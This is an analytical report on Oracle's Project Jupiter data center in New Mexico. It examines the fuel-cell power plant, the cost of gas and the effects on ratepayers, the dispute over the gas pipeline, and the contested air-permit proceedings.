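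Robin hopes to sell the plant's surplus power to EPE, which would involve two regulators. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission oversees the prices of such wholesale sales. In New Mexico, EPE needs the PRC's approval before it signs a long-term contract to buy power. El Paso Electric's *Amended Application for Approval to Implement DR DER Pilot Project* (2026) requests that approval even for a pilot project.

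Residents would benefit if EPE paid less for the surplus than for power from elsewhere. But Oracle's October proposal to cut permitted emissions would probably leave less surplus to sell. The proposal would allow the plant to generate an average of about 1,600 MW. If the campus needed all of that, any regular sale to EPE would push the plant over its emissions limit.

### Effects on gas prices

Even without a grid connection, the plant could raise electricity bills if its demand for natural gas pushes up the price. EPE also burns gas and passes the cost on to its customers. Oracle's promise to pay for its own energy does not cover higher energy costs for other buyers.

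At the maximum the draft permit allows, the plant would use more than twice as much gas as EPE's own plants. Those plants burned about 140 million cubic feet a day in 2025, based on their carbon dioxide emissions.

| | Million cubic feet of gas a day |
|---|---|
| Project Jupiter, draft permit maximum | 375 |
| Project Jupiter, averaging 1,600 MW | about 245 |
| El Paso Electric's plants | about 140 |
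| All New Mexico homes | about 100 |
| New Mexico's production | about 10,000 |
| US production | about 110,000 |

The plant would be one of the largest gas users in New Mexico, but it would use less than 4% of the state's production and about 0.34% of the country's. Pipelines connect most US producers and buyers, so the national figure matters more for the general price of gas. A rough formula for the effect is:

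Price increase (%) ≈ added demand (%) ÷ (supply response + demand response)

Two elasticities measure how much gas production rises and how much other buyers cut back when the price goes up by 1%. If they add up to 0.3, a cautious assumption for the short run, the plant would raise the price by about 1.1%, or 3 to 4 cents on gas costing $3 per million Btu. Over time, producers could drill more wells and the effect would shrink.

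EPE's plants use about 53 trillion Btu of gas a year, so an increase of 3.5 cents per million Btu would cost its customers about $1.9 million a year. A household using 700 kilowatt-hours a month would pay about 14 cents more a month. If it also burned 50 million Btu of gas a year for heating, it would pay another $1.75 a year.

Local conditions could make the effect smaller or larger. The plant would be near the Permian Basin, where pipeline shortages have at times left producers with so much unsold gas that they paid buyers to take it. A new customer there would mostly use gas that had few other outlets. But EPE's customers benefit from those low prices and would lose some of the savings as new pipelines and large buyers reduced the surplus.

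The risk is greatest during a winter freeze. Ice can shut down wells and processing plants just as homes need more heat, and the campus would still need gas at a steady rate. Firm contracts, which guarantee space on a pipeline, would protect EPE better than buying at the daily price. Oracle could also reduce the risk by agreeing to pause some computing in an emergency, which would free more gas than EPE's plants normally burn.

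### What makes the cost pledge binding

Oracle has repeated its pledge many times. The broadest version, in *Project Jupiter Will Bring More Than $4.7 Billion to New Mexico* (2026), covers "the project's energy infrastructure and electricity costs." But these are public statements, and residents would probably find it hard to sue Oracle over them if their bills went up. The April announcement ends with a disclaimer that actual results could differ materially from the company's plans and that Oracle has no duty to update them.

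Other documents carry more legal weight, but they bind different companies or cover different things:

| Form of commitment | Who has to comply | Who could enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Public statements | Oracle | Hard for anyone to enforce |
| Private contract for the fuel cells' power | Oracle and the plant's owner | The companies that signed it |
| County bond agreements | The leaseholding companies | Doña Ana County |
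| October service agreement | Oracle and El Paso Electric | Either company |
| Rate or contract approved by the PRC | El Paso Electric and its customer | The PRC |

Oracle's private contract probably requires it to pay for the fuel cells' electricity, since the plant has no other customer that large. But the contract gives residents no rights, and the companies could change it.

The October breach vote, which Willis reported, showed that the bond agreements give the county more influence. The disputed commitment to generate power on site protects ratepayers indirectly by keeping the campus off EPE's system. If the county trades that commitment for Oracle's new benefits package, residents will need another protection, such as a rate that makes Oracle pay the full cost of the connection.

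Texas regulators have imposed a condition of that kind. In December, the state's utility commission approved EPE's plant for Meta but required Meta to pay all of its costs, according to *Texas PUC approves El Paso Electric's $500M gas plant to serve Meta* (Walton, 2026). The commissioners also asked state lawmakers to address costs. The City of El Paso had already asked the commission to extend its planned protections for households to utilities outside the main Texas grid, including EPE (*City Urges State to Extend Data Center Ratepayer Protections*, 2026).

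Oracle has accepted outside review of a power agreement elsewhere. For its data center in Port Washington, Wisconsin, it agreed to pay part of the rising cost of nuclear power that the local utility must buy. The utility expects this to save other customers about $300 million and will submit the agreement to the state regulator (Conway, 2026, *We Energies agreement with Oracle expected to save customers approximately $300 million*). A similar filing in New Mexico would let residents check the price, the length of the contract and the payments due if Oracle left.

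### If Oracle leaves or the plant closes early

If the campus had no grid connection and Oracle left, EPE's customers would lose almost nothing. The plant's owner and lenders would have to find another tenant or sell the equipment. Fuel cells have an advantage because the owner could move thousands of separate units to other sites, although used units would sell for less and might need new power modules. The gas pipeline would be harder to reuse because its owner would need another customer nearby. *Environmental groups file protest against pipeline to power Project Jupiter* (Salas, 2026) puts the pipeline's cost at $60.2 million.

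A small grid connection would pose only a small risk to other customers. At an annual charge of 12% of the equipment's cost, Oracle's $10 million yearly payment would support about $83 million of utility equipment, enough for a substation and some lines but not a large power plant. Such equipment can last 40 years, but the payments would end after 10. Unless Oracle had paid the full construction cost by then, other customers could have to pay part of it.

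Other customers face more risk if EPE builds power plants for the campus. If the utility spent $1 billion and Oracle left without paying an exit fee, other customers would pay about $120 million in the first year, or roughly $9 a month for a household using 700 kilowatt-hours. Regulators can prevent this by requiring minimum payments for the life of the equipment, and cash or a bank guarantee in case those payments stop. A guarantee from Oracle itself would be worth more than one from a local affiliate with few assets.

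Meta's arrangement shows why the end date matters. Its plant is due to start in 2027 and at first supply only the data center. That period lasts five years, and filings leave open how Texas customers would be protected afterward, according to Argus Media's *Meta funds El Paso nat gas plant as interim power fix* (2026). If the plant later joins the grid, customers might get useful capacity at a fair price, or they might pay for a plant that EPE would not otherwise have chosen.

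EPE could also come to depend on Project Jupiter for power. If EPE bought surplus power from the fuel cells instead of building its own plants and the project closed early, EPE would have to replace that power quickly, possibly at a high price. Buying only occasional surplus energy would avoid that problem, but it would not let EPE postpone building new plants.

### What the fuel cells' power would cost

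Project Jupiter's 2,462 MW of fuel cells might cost about $7.4 billion before installation, based on a large recent order. In January 2026, the utility American Electric Power disclosed that it would pay about $2.65 billion for most of the 900 MW of Bloom fuel cells it had an option to buy, or roughly $3,000 per kW and possibly more. EPE's gas plant for Meta would cost about half as much per kW.

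The estimate below assumes that the campus draws an average of 1,600 MW and that the owner finances the plant over 20 years at 8% interest. The maintenance figures are assumptions in line with Bloom's recent service revenue per installed kW.

| Dollars per MWh | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment and installation, at $3,000 or $4,000 per kW | 54 | 72 |
| Maintenance and new modules, at $100 or $150 per kW a year | 18 | 26 |
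| Gas, at $2 or $4 per million Btu | 14 | 28 |
| Total | 86 | 126 |

The total is 8.6 to 12.6 cents per kilowatt-hour, compared with roughly 6 to 7 cents for the average industrial customer in New Mexico. The campus would pay about $300 million to $850 million more a year than it would at 6.5 cents. One reason for the higher cost is that the plant's owner would have to pay for spare capacity, with about a third of the plant idle on average.

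A federal tax credit could narrow the gap. It covers 30% of the cost of fuel-cell projects that start construction after 2025, and would lower the estimate to between $70 and $105 per MWh if the developers qualified. Federal taxpayers would then pay $2.2 billion to $3 billion of the plant's cost, so Oracle would not be paying for all of it, though this would not break its promise about electricity rates.

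The average industrial rate is also too low a benchmark, because EPE could not supply another 1,600 MW from its existing plants. It would have to build new ones and charge Oracle for them, and that would take time. In its filing on the Meta plant, EPE estimated a lead time of up to three years for large gas turbines, KVIA reported. New lines and substations can take longer. One EPE substation project that passed an early planning step in 2023 is due to enter service in May 2028, according to WECC, which oversees grid reliability in the western United States.

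For an AI company, waiting for power can cost far more than expensive electricity. OpenAI reportedly agreed in 2025 to pay Oracle $300 billion over about five years for 4.5 GW of computing capacity, or about $13 billion per GW each year. At full use, that is around $1,500 of revenue per MWh, compared with an extra power cost of $21 to $61 per MWh. Delaying 1 GW by a year would postpone as much revenue as the whole campus would spend on extra power costs in 15 years at the $61 rate. Much of that revenue would go toward buying chips, but chips lose value quickly even when they have no power.

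This advantage depends on the fuel cells arriving sooner than grid power would. *Oracle touts Project Jupiter benefits during tour as wrangling over power continues* (Gentin, 2026) reports that builders had not started on the microgrid by October 2026 because the developers were still waiting for the air permit. The longer the wait, the more Oracle has to gain from a larger connection to EPE, and the more residents' bills will depend on the terms of that connection.

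## Whether the plant can be built, fuelled and kept running

The fuel cells are worth their extra cost to Oracle only if they start supplying power sooner than the grid could, and then keep running. Oracle said in April that the fuel cells would "fully power" the campus, ConstructConnect reported. If "fully" is meant literally, they must power every building from the first onward, even in the worst hour of the year.

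### Bloom's factory

Project Jupiter would need more fuel cells than Bloom had installed in total by late 2025, when the company reported about 1.5 GW at more than 1,200 sites. Bloom reported roughly $1.5 billion in product revenue for 2025. At the price American Electric Power agreed to pay, about $3,000 per kW, that revenue corresponds to about 500 MW of fuel cells. Project Jupiter would therefore require nearly five years of sales at the 2025 rate.

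Bloom's factory could make about 1 GW of fuel cells a year in 2025, more than the company sold that year, and Bloom planned to double that capacity by the end of 2026.

| | Megawatts | Project Jupiter's size in comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Red Lion, Delaware | 24.9 | 99 times |
| South Korean project, on two sites | 80 | 31 times |
| Estimated sales in 2025 | about 500 | 4.9 times |
| Factory capacity in 2025, per year | about 1,000 | 2.5 times |
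| All Bloom systems installed by late 2025 | about 1,500 | 1.6 times |
| Planned factory capacity, per year | about 2,000 | 1.2 times |

At 2 GW a year, Bloom could make all of Project Jupiter's fuel cells in about 15 months if it had no other customers. But it began 2026 with about $6 billion of product orders, or roughly 2 GW at the same price. If half the factory's output went to Project Jupiter, making the fuel cells would take two and a half years. Supplying them all in two years would take about 60% of the output.

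The plant would also keep using factory capacity after it opened. Replacing a fifth of the power modules each year would take about 490 MW of new or rebuilt modules, which is about as much as Bloom sold in 2025 and a quarter of its planned factory capacity. A module shortage in 2032, for example, would reduce the plant's output even if construction had gone perfectly.

Materials could be a tighter limit than factory space. Bloom's ceramic electrolyte contains scandium, a metal that the world produces in tens of tons a year. China is the largest producer and has required export licenses for it since April 2025.

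### What Oracle has ordered

In mid-April 2026, Oracle and Bloom announced an agreement allowing Oracle to buy up to 2.8 GW of fuel cells for its projects in general. They said that 1.2 GW was already under contract and that Bloom had begun installing it at Oracle projects in the United States. The agreement came about two weeks before Oracle announced the switch from turbines, so The Next Web's *Pipeline for $165 Billion Oracle Data Center Delayed to Next Year* (2026) is wrong to describe the 2.8 GW as a later expansion of the Project Jupiter order.

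Under the April plan, Project Jupiter would use 2.45 GW of the agreement's 2.8 GW, leaving 350 MW for all other Oracle sites. If the 1.2 GW already under contract was all for other sites, 1.6 GW would remain for Project Jupiter, about 850 MW less than planned. Oracle could order more, or the 1.2 GW might include some units for New Mexico. It is unlikely to include many, because nobody could install them there without an air permit.

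The full amount is an upper limit, and Oracle has not committed to it. Bloom gave Oracle a warrant, the right to buy about 3.5 million Bloom shares at $113.28 each, so Oracle profits if its orders help push the share price above that level.

The best evidence that Bloom can install quickly is its work at an earlier Oracle site, where it had a system running in 55 days after promising 90, much faster than a utility could build a power plant. But that job was far smaller. Jupiter's 2,275 clusters need foundations, gas pipes and cables across about 300 acres before anyone can connect them.

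### How many spare units the campus needs

Most data centers keep diesel generators for emergencies. The New Mexico Environment Department's draft permit prohibits them at the plant, even as temporary equipment, and leaves the fuel cells to provide all backup power. After a breakdown, the operator would have to get the permit changed before renting diesel generators.

Extra fuel cells would serve as the backup instead. Suppose a small site needs ten Energy Servers to carry its load and each one works 95% of the time, independently of the others. With exactly ten servers, all of them work at once only 60% of the time (0.95 to the tenth power). Two spares raise the chance of having at least ten working servers to 98%, three to 99.7% and four to 99.96%. The small site therefore needs about 40% more equipment than its load requires.

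A large site needs proportionally fewer spares, because the share of units out of service varies less when there are thousands of them. A load of 1,600 MW needs 4,924 servers of 325 kW. The number to install is the smallest one that satisfies:

servers × share working − 5 × √(servers × share working × share down) ≥ 4,924

The square root is the standard deviation, which measures how much the number of working servers varies by chance. Subtracting five standard deviations makes a random shortage practically impossible.

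| Share of servers working | Servers to install | Spares | Spares as a share of the load |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5,267 | 343 | 7% |
| 90% | 5,596 | 672 | 14% |
| 80% | 6,355 | 1,431 | 29% |

The draft permit's 2,462 MW would take about 7,575 servers of this size, 2,651 more than the load needs. The campus could keep running with 35% of the servers out of service. Even if the load were 2,300 MW, 95% of the servers would be enough to meet it.

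The 1,600 MW figure comes from the emissions in the October revision. Oracle described the main change as an enforceable megawatt cap on the fuel cells' operating output and said the campus's computing capacity would stay the same. If the developers still installed all 2,462 MW, about a third of the capacity would be in reserve. If they installed fewer units because of the cap, they would still need at least 1.7 GW, more than the 1.6 GW that might be left under Oracle's agreement with Bloom.

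This calculation is favorable to Bloom because it assumes servers fail independently. A faulty software update or a bad batch of modules could disable hundreds at once, and a dust storm could clog air filters across the whole site. Servers would also share desulfurization skids. With 95 skids, each would clean the gas for about 26 MW of fuel cells, so losing one could stop about 80 servers. The plant has enough spares to lose many skids, provided its pipes and cables let the rest of the plant take over the load.

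The spare servers also have to be kept hot, because a solid oxide cell typically needs many hours to warm up from cold, too long to help in an emergency. The practical way to do this is to run all the servers at part load. At a total output of 1,600 MW, each would run at about 65% of its rating, and if a tenth of them stopped, the others would have to rise to about 72%.

### The record of large Bloom sites

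Bloom's existing sites provide only limited evidence of how reliable its fuel cells are without the grid. Red Lion and the South Korean plants sell their power to the grid, and Intel's fuel cells in Santa Clara run alongside a utility supply. If the fuel cells at these sites produce too little, the owner loses money but no one's power goes out, whereas the same shortfall at Project Jupiter could shut down computers.

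The plant could tolerate the low output that Hunterbrook reported at some Bloom sites if output stayed at that level. If every server produced only 80% of its rating, the plant could still deliver about 1,970 MW, well above 1,600 MW. But the margin has to cover both aging and breakdowns, and if a fifth of the servers were also out of service, the total would fall to about 1,580 MW.

In Delaware, Bloom replaced its original servers with newer models in 2019, about seven years after the first ones started. The plant kept running because Bloom was willing to replace equipment early, and the expense was manageable for a 25 MW site. But replacing Project Jupiter's 2,462 MW early would take more than a year of the expanded factory's entire output.

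### When the gas stops

Spare fuel cells would not help if the gas supply failed, because they all use the same pipeline. The pipeline would hold a small reserve. A line 17.77 miles long and 24 inches across has a volume of about 295,000 cubic feet. At 800 pounds per square inch (an assumed but ordinary pressure), it would contain about 18 million cubic feet of gas, measured at normal pressure. A 1,600 MW load would use about 10 million cubic feet an hour. The operator could use only part of the gas before the pressure fell too low, so the reserve would last perhaps 40 minutes.

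Such failures are rare but do happen. In August 2021 a line on the El Paso Natural Gas system, which would supply Project Jupiter's pipeline, ruptured at Coolidge, Arizona, and killed two people. The damaged line stayed out of service until early 2023, although other lines on the system kept running. In February 2011 a freeze cut gas supplies across New Mexico and disabled much of El Paso Electric's generation. A grid connection would therefore be least reliable in the freezing weather that most threatens the gas supply.

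A short interruption in the fuel supply could cause a much longer shutdown. Without fuel, the cells cool, and air that reaches the hot anodes can turn their nickel back into nickel oxide, which swells and can crack the cell. The operator would have to protect the anodes during the shutdown and then reheat thousands of units slowly. Restarting the whole plant from cold might also require nearly as much outside water as the first fill.

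The companies have also left open the possibility of backup from the public grid. In a statement quoted in the New Mexico Environment Department's analysis, they said they expected the data center to need no further backup beyond what the grid could provide. El Paso Electric could not suddenly replace 1,600 MW, but a connection of 50 or 100 MW could run pumps, controls and a small part of the computing while the fuel cells restarted.

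The plant could also store fuel on site as liquefied natural gas (LNG), which is gas chilled to about −260°F. Generating 1,600 MW for one day would take about 3 million gallons of LNG. The draft permit does not describe any LNG tanks.

Oracle may accept the risk of relying on a single pipeline. A computer training an AI model can save its work every few minutes and resume later, and Oracle could send some customers' requests to other data centers. Batteries would need to last only long enough for an orderly shutdown. On that basis a single pipeline is a reasonable business decision, though the campus would have less protection than a conventional data center with several days of diesel.

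### The missing pipeline

Project Jupiter's immediate problem is that it has no gas supply. Transwestern Pipeline Company, a unit of the Texas company Energy Transfer, wants to build a line, the Green Chile Project, from an existing El Paso Natural Gas pipeline to the campus. According to the Federal Register (2026), the line could deliver 400,000 dekatherms a day to Green Chile Ventures, one of the project's leaseholding companies. A dekatherm is a million Btu, so this is about 388 million cubic feet of ordinary gas a day. That is only 4% more than the draft permit's maximum, but a load of 1,600 MW would use less than two thirds of the line's capacity.

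Transwestern needs permission from three public bodies. On January 29, 2026, it asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) for approval through a fast procedure for routine projects, which lets a company build if nobody objects in time. FERC's staff objected in April. Under the commission's rules, an unresolved protest turns such a request into a full application. FERC issued its *Notice of Schedule for the Preparation of an Environmental Assessment* (2026) on July 24. State Attorney General Raúl Torrez then called the federal review "inadequate" (Bowling, 2026, *New Mexico AG challenges federal commission’s review of proposed Project Jupiter gas*).

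The US Department of the Interior moved much faster. It used emergency procedures to finish its environmental review in 14 days and authorized the line to cross 16 miles of federal land, according to Grant County Beat's *BLM issues rights of way for Green Chile natural gas pipeline*. That leaves less than two miles on other land.

Part of those two miles belongs to the state. Land Commissioner Stephanie Garcia Richard refused to let the pipeline cross it in March and again on July 15. The second time, she cited the small revenue for the state and the harm to the environment (D'Ammassa, 2026, *NM land commissioner blocks Project Jupiter pipeline again*). She wrote that the project would bring "no significant benefits for state lands" (The Next Web). State trust land exists to earn money for schools and other public institutions, so the revenue objection is central to her job. The environmental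 objection is more open to dispute, since another state department regulates emissions.

Her refusal may not be final. Under the Natural Gas Act, a company with a FERC certificate can go to court to take the land it needs, if it pays compensation. In 2021, the US Supreme Court ruled in a case about the PennEast pipeline in New Jersey that this power extends to state-owned land. Transwestern could probably use it if FERC approved the project, though New Mexico could contest both the approval and the taking. Garcia Richard's second term ends at the end of 2026, and her successor could reconsider.

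In July, Oracle said the project was still on schedule (Oladimeji, 2026, *New Mexico Rejects Gas Pipeline for Oracle's 2.5GW Project Jupiter Data Center*). On August 14, Transwestern moved the pipeline's start date from August 15, 2026, to February 1, 2027. Oracle's shares fell about 4% that day. Laying and testing a line of this length usually takes at least two months, even in open desert, so the pipeline would need all its approvals by about the end of November to meet the new date. It still did not have them in October.

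### Gas by truck

On October 8 Bloomberg reported that Oracle might truck gas to the campus. Oracle had already trucked gas to a data center in Salt Lake City for more than a year, according to *Oracle to consider delivering natural gas by truck to Project Jupiter* (Gentin, 2026). *Oracle's 2.45 GW Data Center Is Waiting on a 17-Mile Pipeline* (Nexithon Technologies, 2026) puts the price of trucked gas at four times that of pipeline gas. It also mentions a force majeure notice, a formal declaration that events outside a company's control have kept it from meeting a contract.

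Trucks usually carry compressed natural gas (CNG) in high-pressure cylinders, and a large trailer holds about 400,000 cubic feet. At the draft permit's 6,340 cubic feet per MWh, the calculation for 100 MW is:

100 MW × 24 hours × 6,340 cubic feet ÷ 400,000 cubic feet ≈ 38 truckloads a day

An LNG tanker carries roughly twice as much, about 830,000 cubic feet.

| Output | Million cubic feet a day | CNG truckloads a day | LNG truckloads a day |
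|---|---|---|---|
| 60 MW | 9 | 23 | 11 |
| 100 MW | 15 | 38 | 18 |
| 400 MW (a quarter of the campus) | 61 | 152 | 74 |
| 1,600 MW | 243 | about 610 | about 295 |
| 2,462 MW (the whole plant) | 375 | about 940 | about 450 |

Supplying the whole plant with compressed natural gas would take a truckload every 92 seconds, and each truck would also have to make a return trip. Trucks could supply enough gas to start part of one building, but they could not replace the pipeline.

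Other projects support that estimate of what is practical. Data Center Post reports that the gas hauler Certarus will be the main supplier for an unnamed owner's 60 MW data center near Salt Lake City. Certarus also has a contract worth more than $300 million to supply another data center for two and a half years from mid-2027. If that gas costs $12 per million Btu, four times a pipeline price of $3, the contract would buy enough to run about 175 MW of fuel cells. In Ohio, Chesapeake Utilities has trucked gas to a data center development north of Columbus, and its pipeline subsidiary agreed to build a line to a data center's fuel-cell plant, according to S&P Global.

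A rise in the price of gas from $3 to $12 per million Btu would not deter Oracle. It would add about $140,000 a day to the gas bill for 100 MW, while 100 MW of computing would bring in about $3.6 million a day at the rate OpenAI reportedly agreed to pay.

Trucks would add to local air pollution, however. If each one made a 40-mile round trip from the existing pipeline and emitted 3 grams of NOx per mile, which is plausible for a modern diesel truck, 38 trips a day would add about 1.8 tons of NOx a year. The fuel cells they supplied would account for about 1.5 tons of the plant's NOx limit, so trucking could roughly double the NOx associated with those fuel cells, and longer trips would add more.

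The draft permit does not cover this traffic and lists conditions for haul roads as "not required." Unloading could also be a problem. Gas cools sharply as it leaves a high-pressure trailer, and suppliers often warm it with gas-fired heaters. The draft bans unlisted emission sources, which seems to rule out those heaters, so the operator would need electric ones or a change to the permit.

Trucking in gas would avoid the pipeline dispute but not the wait for the air permit, because Oracle cannot use gas from any source until it has permission to install the fuel cells.

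### What stands in the desert

By the fall of 2026, construction of the campus was far ahead of its power supply. Crews were working on the cooling equipment in mid-October. By early November, some buildings were complete but had no permanent source of power, and the developers had for the first time asked to slow the permit process, according to *State, developers ask to delay public hearing on Project Jupiter air quality* (Gentin, 2026).

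| Part of the project | Latest reported state |
|---|---|
| Data center buildings | Some complete, without power (November 5) |
| Cooling equipment | Under construction (mid-October) |
| Fuel-cell plant | Not started, awaiting the air permit (October 19) |
| Gas pipeline | Awaiting approval (October 10), with a target of February 1, 2027 |
| Larger grid connection | Proposed to the county (December 1) |

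The developers chose to start the buildings first, which saves time if every approval arrives but leaves expensive empty halls if one does not. A pipeline finished on February 1 would have no plant to supply unless the state had issued the air permit well before then. Even at Bloom's record speed, the first fuel cells would start 55 days after crews could begin work.

Oracle's request for a grid connection also makes it harder to defend the claim that fuel cells will "fully" power the campus. If the fuel cells are late and El Paso Electric powers the first buildings, the campus would start on the public grid. Occasional backup from the utility would be a smaller exception, but the fuel cells would still not be the only source of power.

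### The price of waiting

Oracle told FERC in May that "time is of the essence." Its reported contract with OpenAI is worth about $13 billion a year per gigawatt, so each month of delay would postpone about $1.1 billion of revenue per gigawatt. If a finished gigawatt were waiting only for the pipeline, the pipeline's move from August to February would postpone about $6 billion.

Oracle's actual loss would be smaller, because most of that revenue would arrive later and Oracle would not yet have to pay for fuel or maintenance. The loss depends mainly on whether the computers have been delivered. Chips and servers for a gigawatt might cost $35 billion. If they lose their value over five years, leaving them idle would waste nearly $600 million a month. Empty buildings, at $10 billion to $15 billion per gigawatt and 7% interest, would cost only about $60 million to $90 million a month. Oracle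 can reduce the loss by sending the chips to other sites until Santa Teresa has power.

OpenAI would lose computing capacity more than money, since a customer would not normally pay Oracle for capacity it had not delivered. OpenAI could use other Stargate campuses or rent capacity from other companies, probably at a higher price. If neither option were available, it would have to delay training new models or limit customers' use of existing ones.

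## The dispute over the air permit

On May 27, 2026, the New Mexico Environment Department (NMED, 2026) reminded Yucca Growth Infrastructure (YGI) that under state rules "no construction, modification, or installation shall begin prior to issuance of the permit." YGI therefore cannot install any fuel cells at the site until it has the air permit. The rule has not stopped work on the data center buildings, because NMED treats the power plant as the only source of emissions.

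A regulator can change a plant far more easily before it is built than after. Max Shepherd, the first hearing officer in the case, said in July that if the plant were built without a thorough investigation, "you'll never get rid of it," because its owners would have too much money invested. The New Mexico Environmental Law Center and the Center for Biological Diversity, which oppose the plant, quoted the remark in their motion to remove Shepherd, *Emergency Motion for Hearing Consistent with Due Process Guarantees* (2026).

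### What NMED must decide

NMED can issue the permit, issue it with conditions or refuse it. Under the state's construction-permit rule, it must refuse if the plant would break an air-quality rule, raise pollution above a state or federal standard, or take an unreasonably long time to complete. It must also refuse if the applicant has not paid the fee, but YGI has paid its $16,170.

Most public objections to Project Jupiter are not grounds for refusing an air permit. NMED cannot refuse one because a campus would use too much water, get a large tax break or raise electricity rates, and the draft permit lists greenhouse gases only for reporting. Opponents have therefore focused on the air modeling, the missing gas supply and the fairness of the procedure.

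The department ruled the application complete on May 27, which gave it 90 days, until August 25, to act. A 90-day extension moved the deadline to November 23.

### The comments and the disputed names

The New Mexico Environment Department (NMED) had received about 22,500 public comments by July 6, three times as many as on the turbines. It noted reports that some were submitted without the knowledge or consent of the people named on them, and said this would be part of the record. According to the opponents' motion, the New Mexico Department of Justice announced on July 9 that it was investigating complaints about comments supporting the project. The opponents link the complaints to a publicity campaign for the project, but neither the complaints nor the announcement of an investigation proves wrongdoing or establishes who filed the comments.

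The number of comments does not decide whether the permit is granted, but it helped opponents get a public hearing, which NMED must hold if there is significant public interest. The department cited that interest when it announced the hearing in early July. In *New Mexico Environment Department to hold hearing for Project Jupiter data center*, Bowling (2026) also mentions the complaints about residents' names. Even if half the comments were false, the remaining 11,000 or so would outnumber those that led to a hearing on the turbines.

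### Three hearing dates in two weeks

The hearing would work much like a trial. Under the New Mexico Environment Department's *Scheduling Order* (2026), each side files its experts' testimony in writing and then questions the other side's experts in person in Sunland Park. Members of the public get three minutes each. The hearing officer then writes a report recommending a decision, and a senior official makes the final decision.

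The parties include YGI, NMED, the Center for Biological Diversity, the clean-energy group New Energy Economy, a youth climate group and two residents, Vivian Fuller and Jose Saldaña Jr. By August, several construction unions and two other state agencies were also receiving the filings.

The argument over the hearing date began at a conference on July 15, where opponents learned that NMED wanted to start the hearing on August 17. They said the department had not invited them and that they had heard about the conference by chance. NMED had already sent newspapers a notice with the August date. On July 16, Shepherd chose October 19 instead, but the newspapers printed the notice the next day. The New Mexico Environment Department's *Amended Notice of Public Hearing* (2026) retracted the original notice in August.

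YGI asked for an emergency conference and argued again for an August 17 hearing. Oracle accused opponents of "deliberately foot-dragging," News From The States reported. On July 27 Shepherd kept the October date and said he would rather look into extending the November deadline. Two days later he moved the hearing to September 14, saying only that this would best serve all the parties.

Shepherd's first order allowed 30 days for written arguments after the transcript was ready, and 15 days for objections to the hearing officer's report. Those 45 days have to fit between the hearing and the deadline, along with the hearing itself, the transcript, the report and the decision:

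| Hearing date | Who chose it | Days until November 23 | Days left after the 45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 17 | NMED and YGI | 98 | 53 |
| September 14 | Shepherd, on July 29 | 70 | 25 |
| October 19 | Shepherd, on July 16 | 35 | none (10 short) |

The developers were therefore right that an October hearing would miss the deadline unless Shepherd shortened the later steps. But the deadline was less firm than they suggested. NMED's lawyer, Christopher Vigil, said at the July 27 conference that it was "the norm" for cases to run past the deadline.

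The September schedule gave the opponents little time to review evidence. Their expert testimony was due on August 24, the day NMED planned to hand over its administrative record, which Vigil expected to run to thousands of pages. Motions to exclude the other side's evidence were due the same day, before anyone had time to read it and ten days before rebuttal testimony was due.

### Discovery, the gas supply and Shepherd's recusal

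Shepherd also reversed his position on discovery, in which one party can demand documents and answers from another before a hearing. In July he said he would allow it. The Center and the residents then asked YGI and NMED about pollutants they believed the application had left out and about how soon YGI could build the plant. YGI and NMED refused to answer, and on August 12 Shepherd ruled that the rules did not allow discovery in air-permit cases.

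That ruling may have been correct. Shepherd's remarks in July suggest that the written rule provides for discovery only in solid-waste cases, and that he first read it more broadly because the limit made no sense to him. The opponents still had a fair complaint about timing, since they had relied on the earlier reading for weeks and had 12 days left to finish their testimony.

A third reversal concerned the gas supply. On August 4, New Energy Economy asked Shepherd to dismiss the application because the state land commissioner had refused to let the plant's pipeline cross state land, leaving the plant without a fuel supply. The group cited the rule against plants that would take unreasonably long to complete. Shepherd at first agreed that the question needed quick answers, and the New Mexico Environment Department's *Order* (2026) required the parties to respond. On August 10, one day before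 the responses were due, he withdrew that order and left the question for the hearing. He also required New Energy Economy to prove that no other legal fuel supply existed, which is odd because an applicant normally has to prove its own case.

The Center and the residents supported the motion to dismiss, adding that the minerals in Bloom's cells are scarce and that Bloom has never supplied a plant this large. These points raise serious doubts about the schedule but probably don't justify refusing the permit by themselves. State rules let NMED cancel a permit if construction has not started within two years, so they evidently allow long delays. The pipeline company's target of February 2027 falls well within that period. The argument would be much stronger if federal regulators or the courts finally blocked the pipeline.

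On August 19 the law center, representing the residents, and the Center for Biological Diversity asked for Shepherd's removal. New Mexico courts ask whether an ordinary person in the judge's place might be tempted to favor one side, so the groups did not have to prove actual bias. They pointed to the three reversals and to Shepherd's comment that the plant could be "extraordinarily beneficial" to the state. But within about a minute of that comment, he also called for a thorough examination and supported the later hearing date. The groups noted that Oracle representatives met the governor on the afternoon of July 27, two days before Shepherd moved the hearing. The governor's calendar confirms the meeting but does not show what they discussed.

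Shepherd stepped down on August 22. Willis (2026) points out in *Project Jupiter hearing officer recuses after groups allege bias* that his recusal was not a finding of bias.

The groups also accused NMED of favoring the project. In a February 2025 memorandum with BorderPlex, the state said it "desires the development and construction" of the campus and would try to process applications on time. It named NMED among the agencies involved. Processing applications on time does not mean approving them, but the memorandum gives opponents a reason to distrust NMED, which decides on the permit.

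NMED's staff challenged parts of YGI's application, so the groups go too far in calling the review a "barely disguised rubber stamp." The staff removed the 15% margin from YGI's greenhouse gas estimate. They also rejected YGI's claim that start-up and maintenance emissions were too small to regulate, because they could not verify how often workers would purge the gas filters. The groups have a stronger case on procedure, because NMED pressed for the earliest date, opposed discovery and released its record late.

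### The Supreme Court case

New Energy Economy took the dispute to the New Mexico Supreme Court in August. It argued that the fast schedule and the refusal of discovery amounted to a "trial by ambush," and that a hearing was premature while the plant had no approved gas pipeline. On Sunday night, August 23, the court halted the permit process until further notice, according to Davis (2026) in *Project Jupiter air quality permit process paused*.

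The developers asked the court to let part of the process continue, arguing that NMED could not otherwise meet its deadline. News From The States reported that the justices unanimously refused on September 1. "A stay means stop," said Mariel Nanasi, New Energy Economy's director, in Searchlight New Mexico's *Project Jupiter developers urge New Mexico Supreme Court*.

The developers replied the next day that Shepherd's reversals were ordinary scheduling decisions within his authority. They said opponents could appeal afterward if the hearing turned out to be unfair. They also argued that every day of delay harmed New Mexicans who would benefit from the project.

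The August 19 motion cites a 2022 ruling by the same court, *Resolute Wind 1*, that was helpful to the opponents. The court said that a fast but manageable schedule with limited discovery is lawful, but a procedure that denies a party any chance to develop evidence on a disputed fact is not. The dispute was therefore mainly about whether the opponents could still prepare a real case by August 24. They could hire experts and study the application, but they could not question YGI or read most of NMED's record in time.

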